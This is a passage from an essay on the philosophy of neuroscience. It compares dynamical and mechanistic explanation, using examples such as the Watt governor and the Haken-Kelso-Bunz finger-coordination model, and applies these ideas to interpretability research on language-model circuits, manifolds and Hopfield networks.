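In 1995 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder used a steam engine to question the idea that the mind works like a digital computer. James Watt's governor keeps an engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, which swing outward as the spindle speeds up. The arms are linked to a valve, so when they rise they let less steam into the engine, which then slows down. If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω is the engine's speed, then

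d²θ/d*t*² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/d*t*.

The first term is the outward effect of the rotation, where *n*ω is the speed of the spindle. The second is the pull of gravity *g* on arms of length *l*, and the third is friction. The arms come to rest when the first two terms cancel, at cos θ = *g*/(*l*(*n*ω)²). With arms half a metre long and *g* rounded to 10, a spindle turning at 5 radians per second holds them at about 37 degrees. At 6.3 radians per second they rise to about 60 degrees and partly close the valve. A second equation describes how the valve setting changes the engine's speed.

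A computer doing this job might measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate a correction. Van Gelder pointed out that the governor has no such sequence of steps, because the arms and the engine influence each other continuously. He also argued that the angle of the arms does not represent the speed, because their relationship is too intricate for one simply to stand for the other. William Bechtel argued in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle does represent the speed.

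Van Gelder and Robert Port proposed to understand cognition in the same way. Bechtel quotes them describing a single system of brain, body and environment whose parts change together, rather than a brain that manipulates static representations. The Hopfieldian view adopts the attractors and trajectories but keeps representations central. Barack and Krakauer could still agree with van Gelder that the governor has no representations. Under their strict definition, a representation must be able to occur without its usual cause, but the governor's arms stay up only while the spindle turns.

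The governor is a poor test of whether a dynamical explanation can leave out parts, because its equations describe arms, a spindle and an engine, which already makes them close to a mechanistic explanation. A model whose main variable is not a property of any part is a better test.

### Two moving fingers

The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of 1985 is such a case, and philosophers on both sides have used it. It describes what happens when people move their two index fingers back and forth at the same rate. In the in-phase pattern, the fingers bend and straighten together. In the anti-phase pattern, one bends while the other straightens. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, report that people who start in anti-phase and speed up switch suddenly to in-phase at some critical rate, whereas people who start in-phase never switch.

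The model has one state variable, the relative phase φ. This is the difference between the fingers' positions in their cycles, so it is 0 for in-phase movement and π (180 degrees) for anti-phase movement. It changes according to

dφ/d*t* = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ,

where *a* and *b* are positive and the ratio *b*/*a* falls as the fingers move faster.

Both sines are zero at φ = 0 and at φ = π, so either pattern can in principle continue indefinitely. Whether it does depends on what happens after a small disturbance. Suppose that the fingers are slightly off the anti-phase pattern, with φ = π + ε. For small ε, sin φ is about −ε and sin 2φ is about 2ε, so

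dε/d*t* ≈ *a*ε − 4*b*ε = (*a* − 4*b*)ε.

The deviation shrinks if 4*b* is greater than *a* and grows if 4*b* is less than *a*, so the anti-phase pattern loses its stability when *b*/*a* falls below 1/4. Near the in-phase pattern, the same steps give dε/d*t* ≈ −(*a* + 4*b*)ε, so the deviation always shrinks and the pattern is stable at any speed.

If *a* is 1 per second, a deviation of 10 degrees from anti-phase develops as follows:

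| *b*/*a* | Speed of movement | Deviation after one second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slow | 3.7 degrees |
| 0.3 | Faster | 8.2 degrees |
| 0.2 | Above the critical rate | 12.2 degrees |

Besides the switch, the model predicts that people approaching the critical rate should take longer to recover from a small push and should recover from a narrower range of pushes. The range narrows because the unstable point between the two stable patterns, where cos φ = −*a*/(4*b*), moves closer to anti-phase. It is 60 degrees away when *b*/*a* is 0.5, but only 34 degrees away when *b*/*a* is 0.3. Random variation in the movement should also grow, and may tip the fingers into the in-phase pattern slightly before the critical rate. Finally, people who have switched should stay in-phase when they slow down again, because the in-phase pattern is still stable. Experimenters have found both the slower recovery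 and the larger random variation.

### The mapping requirement

Neither φ nor *b*/*a* refers to anything in the nervous system. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, conclude that such a model, however accurate, only describes the phenomenon. They require an explanatory model to map onto a mechanism. Its variables must correspond to the mechanism's components or to their activities, properties or organization, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the components.

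They worry that a formula can summarize a pattern without explaining why the pattern holds or when it would break down. If a drug weakened the connections between the two sides of the brain, we couldn't tell from the finger equation whether *a* or *b* should change, or by how much. Zednik adds that the equation doesn't specify which systems it applies to. We have to know already that a pair of fingers behaves like two coupled oscillators, which we could learn from a description of the nerves and muscles.

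How much the requirement rules out depends on how strictly one reads it. According to Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Kaplan has elsewhere asked only that at least one variable correspond to an identifiable component and that some causal dependencies match. But Kaplan and Craver also hold that a model that meets the requirement explains more if it includes more relevant detail about the mechanism. By that standard, a more detailed circuit explanation would normally be better than a Hopfieldian one, even if the Hopfieldian one met the lenient requirement.

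### Laws and predictions

Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein had already argued against this view in 2008, holding that models are "sufficient as explanations" if they accurately describe what happens and predict what would have happened in other circumstances. Their position resembles the older covering-law account, in which explaining an event means deducing it from a law and the conditions at the time. Newton's laws explain the moon's orbit in this way, without describing the moon's parts.

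The finger equation is as general as one expects a law to be. Fuchs and Kelso report that researchers have extended it to coordination between an arm and a leg, a limb and a metronome, and two people who watch each other move. No nerves connect the two people, so the equation's success cannot depend on one particular circuit.

Prediction alone is too weak a test of explanation, since a falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it. Adding predictions about other circumstances helps only if they cover what would happen if someone *changed* the variable. Forcing the barometer's needle down would not cause a storm, whereas making people move their fingers faster causes the switch. The finger model's advantage over the barometer therefore comes from its causal content, not its accuracy.

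Zednik doubts that dynamical explanations typically rely on laws. He discusses a model of infants who keep reaching for a toy's old hiding place and a model of a simulated agent that sorts objects by shape. Both models use differential equations, and he finds that both describe mechanisms, some of whose parts are in the body or the environment.

### Showing which details do not matter

Ross accepts that mechanisms explain much in neuroscience but argues that they cannot explain everything. An explanation of why a particular rat neuron fires as it does will mention its ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross its membrane. But a detailed model of that neuron cannot explain why neurons with very different channels all fire in the same way, because they do not share those details.

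Her example is a type of firing that Alan Hodgkin identified in crab neurons in 1948. The firing rate of what he called class I neurons starts near zero and rises smoothly as the input current increases, while that of class II neurons jumps from zero to a fairly high rate. Class I neurons occur in crustaceans and make up most of the mammalian cortex, even though neurons can differ in their ion channels. Potassium channels alone come in more than 100 molecular forms, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen kinds of channel.

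In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that all models with a certain bifurcation, which class I neurons share, can be transformed into one equation:

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)*r*.

Here θ is the neuron's position on a circle that runs from rest through a spike and back, θ′ is its rate of change, and *r* depends on the input. When *r* is negative, the circle has a resting point where θ stays. When *r* is positive, it has none, so θ keeps going around and the neuron fires once per lap. Each lap takes π/√*r* units of time, so the firing rate is √*r*/π. As *r* increases from zero, the rate rises continuously from zero, and quadrupling *r* doubles it. This is the class I pattern, derived without reference to the channels.

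Ross concedes that the equation alone might merely describe the pattern. The equation explains the pattern only together with the proof that the differences between the neurons drop out. The philosopher Robert Batterman calls this a minimal model explanation. Ross argues that it fails the mapping requirement, because θ stands for the behaviour of the whole neuron and *r* for an input from outside. Adding details about one animal's channels would also make the explanation worse, since it would no longer cover other animals. Kaplan and Craver had dismissed such similarities between systems, writing that they do "nothing to explain the phenomenon we wanted to explain". Ross answers that the similarity is the phenomenon to be explained here.

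This is a convincing counterexample to the claim that every explanation in neuroscience describes a mechanism. But it gives less support for ignoring mechanisms, because the proof applies only to neurons that have the right bifurcation. Researchers must first establish that a given neuron has this bifurcation, and their models of channels and currents help them do so.

The finger model has a partial argument of the same type. Its equation describes a state rolling downhill on a landscape of height *V*, with dφ/d*t* = −d*V*/dφ. The landscape must repeat every full cycle. If the two fingers are interchangeable, swapping them turns φ into −φ and must leave *V* the same. Any smooth landscape with both properties is a sum of cosines, and the two simplest terms are

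*V* = −*a* cos φ − *b* cos 2φ,

whose slope gives the finger equation. Two symmetric oscillators can thus obey this equation whatever they consist of, provided that their relative phase evolves on its own and the higher terms are small. The symmetry explains the form of the equation, but not why *b*/*a* falls when people speed up. For that, one has to look at how the oscillators work.

### Complement or rival

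Kaplan later argued, both in work with Bechtel and on his own, that dynamical models belong within mechanistic explanation. In *Moving parts*, he treats dynamics as a powerful way to describe how a mechanism's activities unfold over time. On this account, a good explanation of the fly's compass needs both the equations and the parts, which have different roles in it.

Kaplan and Craver support this reading with later work by Scott Kelso, one of the finger model's creators. He and his colleagues modeled the brain activity of people who tapped a finger in time with a sound. Their model treats the neocortex as a continuous sheet with three special regions, one that receives the sound, one that drives the finger and one that receives signals from the finger. Kaplan and Craver take this as a sign that even Kelso saw the need for a mechanism.

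Lamb and Chemero (2014), in *Structure and Application of Dynamical Models in Cognitive Science*, object that the newer model is dynamical too. The regions and the sheet influence each other so strongly that one cannot define the behaviour of either alone. The model also yields an equation for relative phase with nearly the same form as the original. They argue that if models at several scales agree in this way, an explanation must include the constraint the scales share, whatever the system is made of.

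Part of this disagreement is about the word "mechanism". Lamb and Chemero reserve it for systems of separate parts whose interactions are mostly linear. By that standard, even the half-centre model would not describe a mechanism, because its two groups of neurons interact too strongly. Zednik also applies the word to systems whose parts affect each other continuously.

Zednik also allows an operation to be spread over many units. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman trained a recurrent network to predict the next word of a sentence and applied PCA to its hidden activity. The analysis revealed three operations, which identified whether a noun was singular or plural, whether it was subject or object, and whether a verb needed an object. No single unit performed any of them, but he still counts them as operations of a mechanism. On this broader definition, a latent circuit is also a mechanistic explanation,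 and it connects the dynamics of a population to parts that are patterns of activity. Hopfieldians can then accept complementarity without conceding much. The remaining dispute is whether the explanation has to extend down to neurons and synapses.

### High-level causes

Kaplan and Craver's idea of a causal relation comes from the philosopher James Woodward. On his interventionist theory, explaining an outcome means citing factors that would change it if someone intervened on them. These factors don't have to be small parts. For example, when an experimenter raises the rate of movement with a faster metronome, the fingers switch to the in-phase pattern. The rate is therefore a cause of the switch, so the finger model explains at least the switch.

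A high-level variable can fail the test if its effect depends on how one sets it. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of the firing rates of two neurons. Setting the sum to 10 has the same effect whether the rates are 5 and 5 or 8 and 2, so one can treat the sum as a cause. If the muscle instead responds to twice the first rate plus the second, these two settings produce responses of 15 and 18. Setting the sum to 10 then has no definite effect, and the sum is a poor candidate for a cause even if it usually correlates with the response.

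Grosse-Wentrup, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-cognitive multilevel causal modeling*, turn this requirement into a method for finding cognitive states in recordings. They define a cognitive state as a causally meaningful abstraction of a neuronal state, and compare it to the temperature of a gas. Many arrangements of molecular motion give the same temperature, and one can predict whether the gas will ignite equally well from its temperature or from the average energy of its molecules. Neuronal states likewise constitute cognitive states rather than cause them, since nobody could change a cognitive state without changing the neurons. Causes and effects then run in parallel on the two levels.

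One of Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues' conditions is that the present state must contain everything from the past that matters for the next state. If a stimulus affects the activity both now and two steps later, the state in between may seem to cause an effect that comes from the stimulus. They therefore test recordings for this condition before interpreting the states causally. They applied the method to calcium imaging of the worm *C. elegans* and obtained a graph of a few states, which summarizes the worm's neural manifold and its relation to behaviour. The graph comes from recordings, so causal claims based on it are predictions that still need to be tested with experiments on the worm's neurons.

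This approach gives a more precise version of the earlier test for first-level explainers, which was whether anything else matters once they are held fixed. If an abstraction is causally consistent, the neuronal details make no further difference to the behaviour in question. But the approach does not rank the levels. The energy of the molecules also correctly explains why the gas ignited, so a Hopfieldian still needs a reason to put the population's state first.

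### Planning a reach

Barack and Krakauer's account of movement planning is a good case for comparing these criteria. Before a monkey reaches, the state of a neural population moves along a path that depends on the coming movement, and similar reaches have similar paths. When the monkey gets the signal to go, the state at the end of the path becomes the starting point of a second dynamical system, whose rotating activity controls the arm. Barack and Krakauer regard the plan as a representation and the rotating activity as non-representational.

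A two-dimensional rotation shows how a starting point can determine a movement. Suppose the state circles the origin anticlockwise at a fixed speed, and a muscle responds to the state's first coordinate. If the state starts at (2, 0), the muscle's input begins at its peak and declines, whereas starting at (0, −2) makes the input rise from zero. The rule of motion is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the planned starting state.

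This explanation probably meets the lenient mapping requirement, because the premotor cortex is an identifiable part of the brain and the state consists of its firing rates. It fails a stricter version, which would require identifying the connections that make the activity rotate. It is a fairly good source of predictions. If similar reaches have similar paths, the path for an untested target should lie between those for its neighbours. But activity that merely correlates with the plan could yield the same prediction.

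To meet Ross's standard, a Hopfieldian would have to show that differences in wiring are irrelevant to the behaviour being explained. The four-neuron networks with identical manifolds only partly show this, because their wiring still mattered after a perturbation. Wiring might likewise be irrelevant to ordinary reaching movements but matter for recovery from a disturbance. A minimal model of planning would need a proof that wiring is irrelevant across a specified range of circuits and behaviours, which Barack and Krakauer do not provide.

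The interventionist test is the most informative of these because it separates a plan that controls the reach from activity that only accompanies it. An experimenter would have to push the state from the plan for one reach to the plan for another, stimulating different sets of neurons on different trials. If the monkey made the second reach each time, the planned state would qualify as a cause. If the result depended on which neurons were stimulated, the explanation would have to mention those neurons. The account of planning is a plausible causal hypothesis, but recordings of ordinary reaches cannot confirm it, because the sight of the target might set the premotor state and also guide the arm by a separate route.

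Such experiments are much easier in language models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing the position on the character-count curve moved the predicted line break, which satisfies a first interventionist test. But Gurnee and colleagues inserted average activations, and an average is only one of many activation vectors that correspond to the same count. One could test whether the count itself is the cause by inserting activations from individual tokens that share a count but differ in other ways, and checking whether the line break moves to the same place each time.

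## Whether circuit research on language models is Sherringtonian

Zou and colleagues argued for representation engineering partly on the premise that mechanistic interpretability explains networks by neurons and the connections between them. But when they describe circuits in more detail, they include connections between "individual neurons or features". A neuron is a single unit, while a feature is usually a direction to which many units contribute. Circuits built from features therefore fit the Sherringtonian view only in part, though circuits built from neurons fit it closely.

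### Neurons and attention heads as nodes

Researchers found some of the earliest circuits in InceptionV1, an image classifier. According to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), Chris Olah and colleagues found in 2020 that this network combines line detectors into curve detectors. The detectors were neurons with fairly clear meanings, and the weights between them showed how one detector built on another.

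The circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete a sentence with the right person's name has attention heads as its nodes. A head is much larger than a neuron, but the Sherringtonian view also allows whole brain areas as nodes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that large nodes play many unrelated roles in different texts. A label that suits a head in one task may therefore be wrong in another.

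Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took the opposite approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) and trained transformers whose individual units are easier to interpret. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node fixed at its average activation. A node was a single neuron or coordinate of an attention head or the residual stream, and an edge was one nonzero weight.

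In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

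A circuit with 7 nodes and 4 edges determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an open-bracket signal over all preceding tokens. If each open bracket counts as 1, a nested list with two open brackets among 40 tokens gives an average of 0.05, the same as a flat list with one open bracket among 20. The circuit should therefore misclassify long nested lists as flat. Gao and colleagues found that the full model made this error, and that ordinary transformers of similar ability were vulnerable to it too.

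Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, unlike in ordinary models. This is about as Sherringtonian as an explanation of a transformer can be. But the researchers built these networks to be readable. The models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The results show that a network can have such circuits, but not that ordinary language models do.

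The best evidence about ordinary models comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by measuring the MLP's output to the residual stream, where the coordinates have no special meaning. Measuring the neurons' own activations gave circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject.

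Arora and colleagues also asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

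The connections were harder to simplify. In the agreement task, preserving more than 80 percent of the behaviour required about 100,000 edges, compared with nine edges in the whole string-closing circuit. A short list of neurons is useful, but a Sherringtonian also needs to explain what the connections between them do, and 100,000 are too many for a person to read.

### Circuits of features

Most circuit research on large language models nevertheless no longer uses neurons as nodes, because superposition makes many neurons respond to unrelated things. Researchers instead train a second network to re-express the model's activity using many features, only a few of which are active at once.

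An attribution graph shows how such features affect one another on a single prompt. To make one, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a network that tries to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from features. Most nodes in the graph are active features. The others are the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs, and the errors that the transcoder leaves. An edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength

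*a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ,

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* on this prompt and *w*ₛₜ is a "virtual weight". In the simplest case, the virtual weight is the dot product of the direction that *s* writes to the residual stream and the direction that *t* reads from it. If *s* writes (0.6, 0.8) and *t* reads (1, 0.5), the virtual weight is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. With an activation of 3, *s* then adds 3 to the input of *t*.

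One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" excite features for saying the first letter of each word, and these excite a feature for saying "DAG".

A feature circuit has the form of a Sherringtonian algorithm, since each node has its own content and passes a signal on through weighted connections. But the nodes are patterns over many units, much like those of a latent circuit. The edges are virtual weights, each of which sums all the linear paths from one direction to another, through attention heads and along the residual stream, rather than connecting two particular units. Feature circuits are therefore Sherringtonian at Marr's algorithmic level, while their implementation is closer to the Hopfieldian view.

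A defender of Zou and colleagues' premise could argue that the features are neurons, but they are the transcoder's neurons, so the graph is a neuron-level explanation of a different network. When the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. For an individual graph, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back in so that the output matches exactly. The mechanisms could still differ, so they also change features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph. The effects generally agree, with some deviations. The graphs also hold the attention patterns fixed, so they show what information moves between tokens but not why a head attends where it does.

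### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition is a good test case because researchers have explained, down to the weights, how a small transformer does it. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. A clock does the same with 12, so seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock.

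The network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*. On a 12-hour clock, *w* is 30 degrees, which puts 8 at 240 degrees and 7 at 210. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The embedding turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. This gives (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−0.87, −0.5) for 7.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values according to two trigonometric identities:
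 cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*,
 sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
 For 8 and 7 the results are 0 and 1, the point at 90 degrees.
3. The output weights give each possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which they can calculate as a weighted sum of the two results. The answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

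The two angles add up to 450 degrees, which is the same position on the circle as 90, so adding them gives the remainder without a separate step. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the "circle-wrapping trick".

With 113 numbers on one circle, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, and the right answer would score 1. The network avoids this near-tie by using five circles, around which the numbers from 0 to 112 go 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

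The evidence for this account is unusually complete. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each circle, capture almost all of the weights from the MLP neurons to the output. Scores calculated from the formula account for 95 percent of the variance in the network's actual scores. Removing the five frequencies reduces performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improves it.

This explanation is hard to assign to one view. Nanda and colleagues found the trigonometry in the weights, and most MLP neurons handle a single frequency, so a Sherringtonian can divide the network into five groups of specialized cells. But the explanation refers to positions on a circle and to rotation, which is movement within a representational space. The network trained on only 30 percent of the possible pairs of numbers and reached nearly perfect accuracy on the rest. Rotation explains this because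 it works for every pair, while a list of weights would explain it only after someone noticed that the weights perform a rotation. The Hopfieldian description therefore seems the better first-level explanation, with the weights at the second level.

Later research corrected part of this account by looking at whole groups of neurons. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that some networks use the method above, which they called the Clock, while others use a "Pizza" method that adds the two points as vectors. For 8 and 7 on the 12-hour clock, the sum is an arrow of length 1.93 at 225 degrees, halfway between the two numbers. The rest of the network must in effect double this angle to get 450 degrees. The arrow is shorter when the numbers are farther apart, and for opposite numbers such as 8 and 2 the two points cancel.

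Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, grouped neurons by frequency and examined the combined input to each group. In one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks, two principal components accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as expected of a Pizza circuit. The same was true of the Pizza network, and hundreds of other networks of both kinds were nearly indistinguishable. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit does not arise naturally. Their finding concerns the neurons' inputs, while Nanda and colleagues read the sines and cosines of the sum from the neurons' outputs. The finding therefore changes the account of step 2 but does not overturn the readout in step 3.

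A population-level analysis thus showed that two supposedly different circuits were nearly the same. However, it relied on knowing what single neurons do. The input to each neuron is approximately

cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *φ*′),

where the phases *φ* and *φ*′ determine which values of *a* and *b* excite it most. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that if the two phases are equal in every neuron, the population forms a disc, and if they vary independently, it forms a torus. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side do form a torus, and the disc is a flattened projection of it. In these networks, the neurons' tuning thus explains the shape of the manifold.

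### Days of the week

Engels and colleagues found similar circles in the large language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in order around them. Experiments that changed the models' activations indicate that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Engels and colleagues treat each circle as a single two-dimensional feature, because no choice of axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A whole circle could therefore be one node in a circuit.

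The representations of the seven days can form a circle without being part of a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues found that mentioning an early hour shifts a day's representation toward the previous day and a late hour toward the next, as if the ring tracked time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Explicit clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees along the ring, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and 99.8 percent of the variation between hours lay outside the ring's plane. Pushing the activations along the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted, while an equal push off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early hours, changed it by one to two hours.

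Gupta and colleagues also moved the activations around the ring in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days, and text from the web produced activations near the seven days but not between them. They conclude that the model has seven separate states. Moving around the ring at a late layer had smoother effects, which agrees with what they say *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports for a late layer. Seven states in a shared space still suit a Hopfieldian explanation, and they resemble the separate memories of Hopfield's network. But the curve that a researcher draws between them may play no part in the model's computation. Citing other research from 2026, Gupta and colleagues note that a model may also arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle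 to compute.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. All three represent a number *a* approximately as a weighted combination of nine quantities, which are *a* itself and the pairs

cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line and a circle together make a helix, and here four circles share one line. The circle with *T* = 10 represents a number's last digit. On it, 47 is at 252 degrees and 28 is at 288. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees, the position of 5, the last digit of 47 + 28 = 75.

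To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with the wrong first number and then inserted activations for the right one. Inserting the actual activations raised the right answer's score by 8.34. Their fitted helix raised it by 7.21, and nine principal components raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than the principal components on some other tasks, including integer division, so the model probably represents more about numbers than the helix captures.

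They then looked for the parts of the model that act on the helix. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix of the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for possible answers. Seventeen of the model's 448 heads were enough to produce 80 percent of the heads' combined effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that a mechanistic explanation needs both a representation and the components that manipulate it.

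### Counting characters in a line

The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku goes furthest in joining the two kinds of description. The model represents the number of characters in the current line on a curve in six dimensions, and the document's line width on a similar curve. It has to compare the two to calculate how much room is left.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this by rotating one curve relative to the other. A simplified version uses two circles with 2 degrees per character. If a head rotates the character count *i* forward by 10 degrees, its match with the line width *k* is

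cos(2° × (*k* − *i* − 5)),

which is greatest when exactly five characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 120 characters wide. The model could not do this if each quantity lay on a straight line. A linear operation can only stretch or shift a single number, so multiplying the two would give a score that keeps growing, with no peak near the end of the line.

A single head cannot precisely determine how many characters remain. The output of the first such head is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different rotations can together tell these cases apart. The model also needs many heads to produce the count. Five heads in the first layer predict it with an *R*² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular directions,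 so a flat boundary can largely separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the same computation as a circuit of features and as the geometry of curves. They regard both descriptions as true, but say that features break the computation into many small pieces and so impose a "complexity tax", which the curves reduce. This favours the Hopfieldian description of the steps that involve counting. For other parts of the task, such as choosing the next word, they had only the features. They also needed the features to find the curves, after largely failing to find the curves without them. In *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) have since looked for the counting manifold in open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families.

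One experiment shows why the connections still matter. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in records of changes to computer code they attend to "@@" instead. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary text, which drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Designing this experiment required knowing which heads build the count and what else they respond to, which the shape of the curve does not show.

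### Steering with one fixed direction

Many circuits may be partly Hopfieldian, and representation engineering may be less Hopfieldian than Zou and colleagues suggest. Reading vectors leave out most of the movement that Hu and colleagues treat as central to the Hopfieldian view. Adding a steering vector moves the activations, but the researcher supplies that movement, and it is the same at every starting point.

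A single vector cannot always express a relation such as "the next day". Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and Tuesday at 51. The step from Monday to Tuesday is the vector (−0.38, 0.78). Adding this vector to Thursday, at 154 degrees, gives a point at 136 degrees and a distance of 1.76 from the centre, which is off the circle and back toward Wednesday. A rotation of the space by 51 degrees takes every day to the next one, so "the next day" is a transformation of the space.

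Fixed directions can still reveal what a model represents, and they may be enough for a simple concept. They can also be part of a Hopfieldian explanation if someone adds an account of how the model's activations move along them. On its own, steering with a fixed direction takes only its unit of analysis from the Hopfieldian view. Steering along a curve follows the shape of the space more closely, but it doesn't explain how the activations move without steering either.

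| Method | Unit of analysis | Cites connections? |
|---|---|---|
| Early vision circuits | Single neurons | Yes |
| Indirect-object circuit | Attention heads | Yes |
| Sparse-weight circuits | Single neurons and coordinates | Yes, individual weights |
| Neuron tracing in ordinary models | Single MLP neurons | Yes, but often too many to read |
| Attribution graphs | Features | Yes, virtual weights on one prompt |
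| Modular addition | Circles, each spread over a group of neurons | Yes |
| Helix and line-length studies | Manifolds | Yes, through heads and MLPs |
| Reading vectors and fixed-direction steering | One direction | No |
| Manifold steering | A curve through activation space | No |

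## Attention as retrieval from a Hopfield network

The attention step of a transformer has the same mathematical form as one update of a modern Hopfield network. This match alone doesn't make transformers Hopfieldian in Barack and Krakauer's sense, because even Hopfield's original network can be explained in terms of its connections. When Zou and colleagues introduced the Hopfieldian view, they also warned that it is "not to be confused with Hopfield networks". But attention is relevant to one of Barack and Krakauer's arguments against the Sherringtonian view, because that argument depends on whether connections can change fast enough to compute.

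### The energy of the 1982 network

Hopfield was not the first to propose a memory of this kind. Burns and Fukai (2023), in *Simplicial Hopfield Networks*, list similar models from the 1970s by Marr, Nakano, Amari, Little and Stanley. In the usual version, each of *N* neurons has a state *s*ᵢ of +1 or −1, and the learning rule sets the weight between neurons *i* and *j* to

*J*ᵢⱼ = the sum over stored patterns *p* of *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ.

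One number, the energy, summarizes how well the whole state agrees with the weights:

*E* = −(the sum over all pairs of neurons of *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ).

In the earlier network of four neurons, the energy is 0 while the second neuron is wrong and −6 once the network has recovered the memory. Whenever a neuron switches to match the sign of its input, the energy falls by twice the size of that input, which is 3 here. The energy never rises and the number of states is finite, so the network must stop at an attractor, a state whose energy no single switch can lower.

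The proof requires symmetric weights, with *J*ᵢⱼ = *J*ⱼᵢ. Hopfield also simulated a network of 30 neurons with random asymmetric weights. The network usually settled into a stable state too, though it sometimes cycled between states or wandered within a small region of state space.

Stored patterns interfere with one another. If a network of 100 neurons holds 14 random patterns and is in one of them, that pattern contributes 99 to each neuron's input, with the sign that matches the neuron's current state. The other 13 add noise of typical size √(13 × 99), or about 36. This noise flips roughly 3 neurons in 1,000, and each error adds to the noise for the other neurons. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 neurons, five patterns were almost always stable. With 15, about half of the patterns led to states with fewer than five errors, and the rest led to quite different states.

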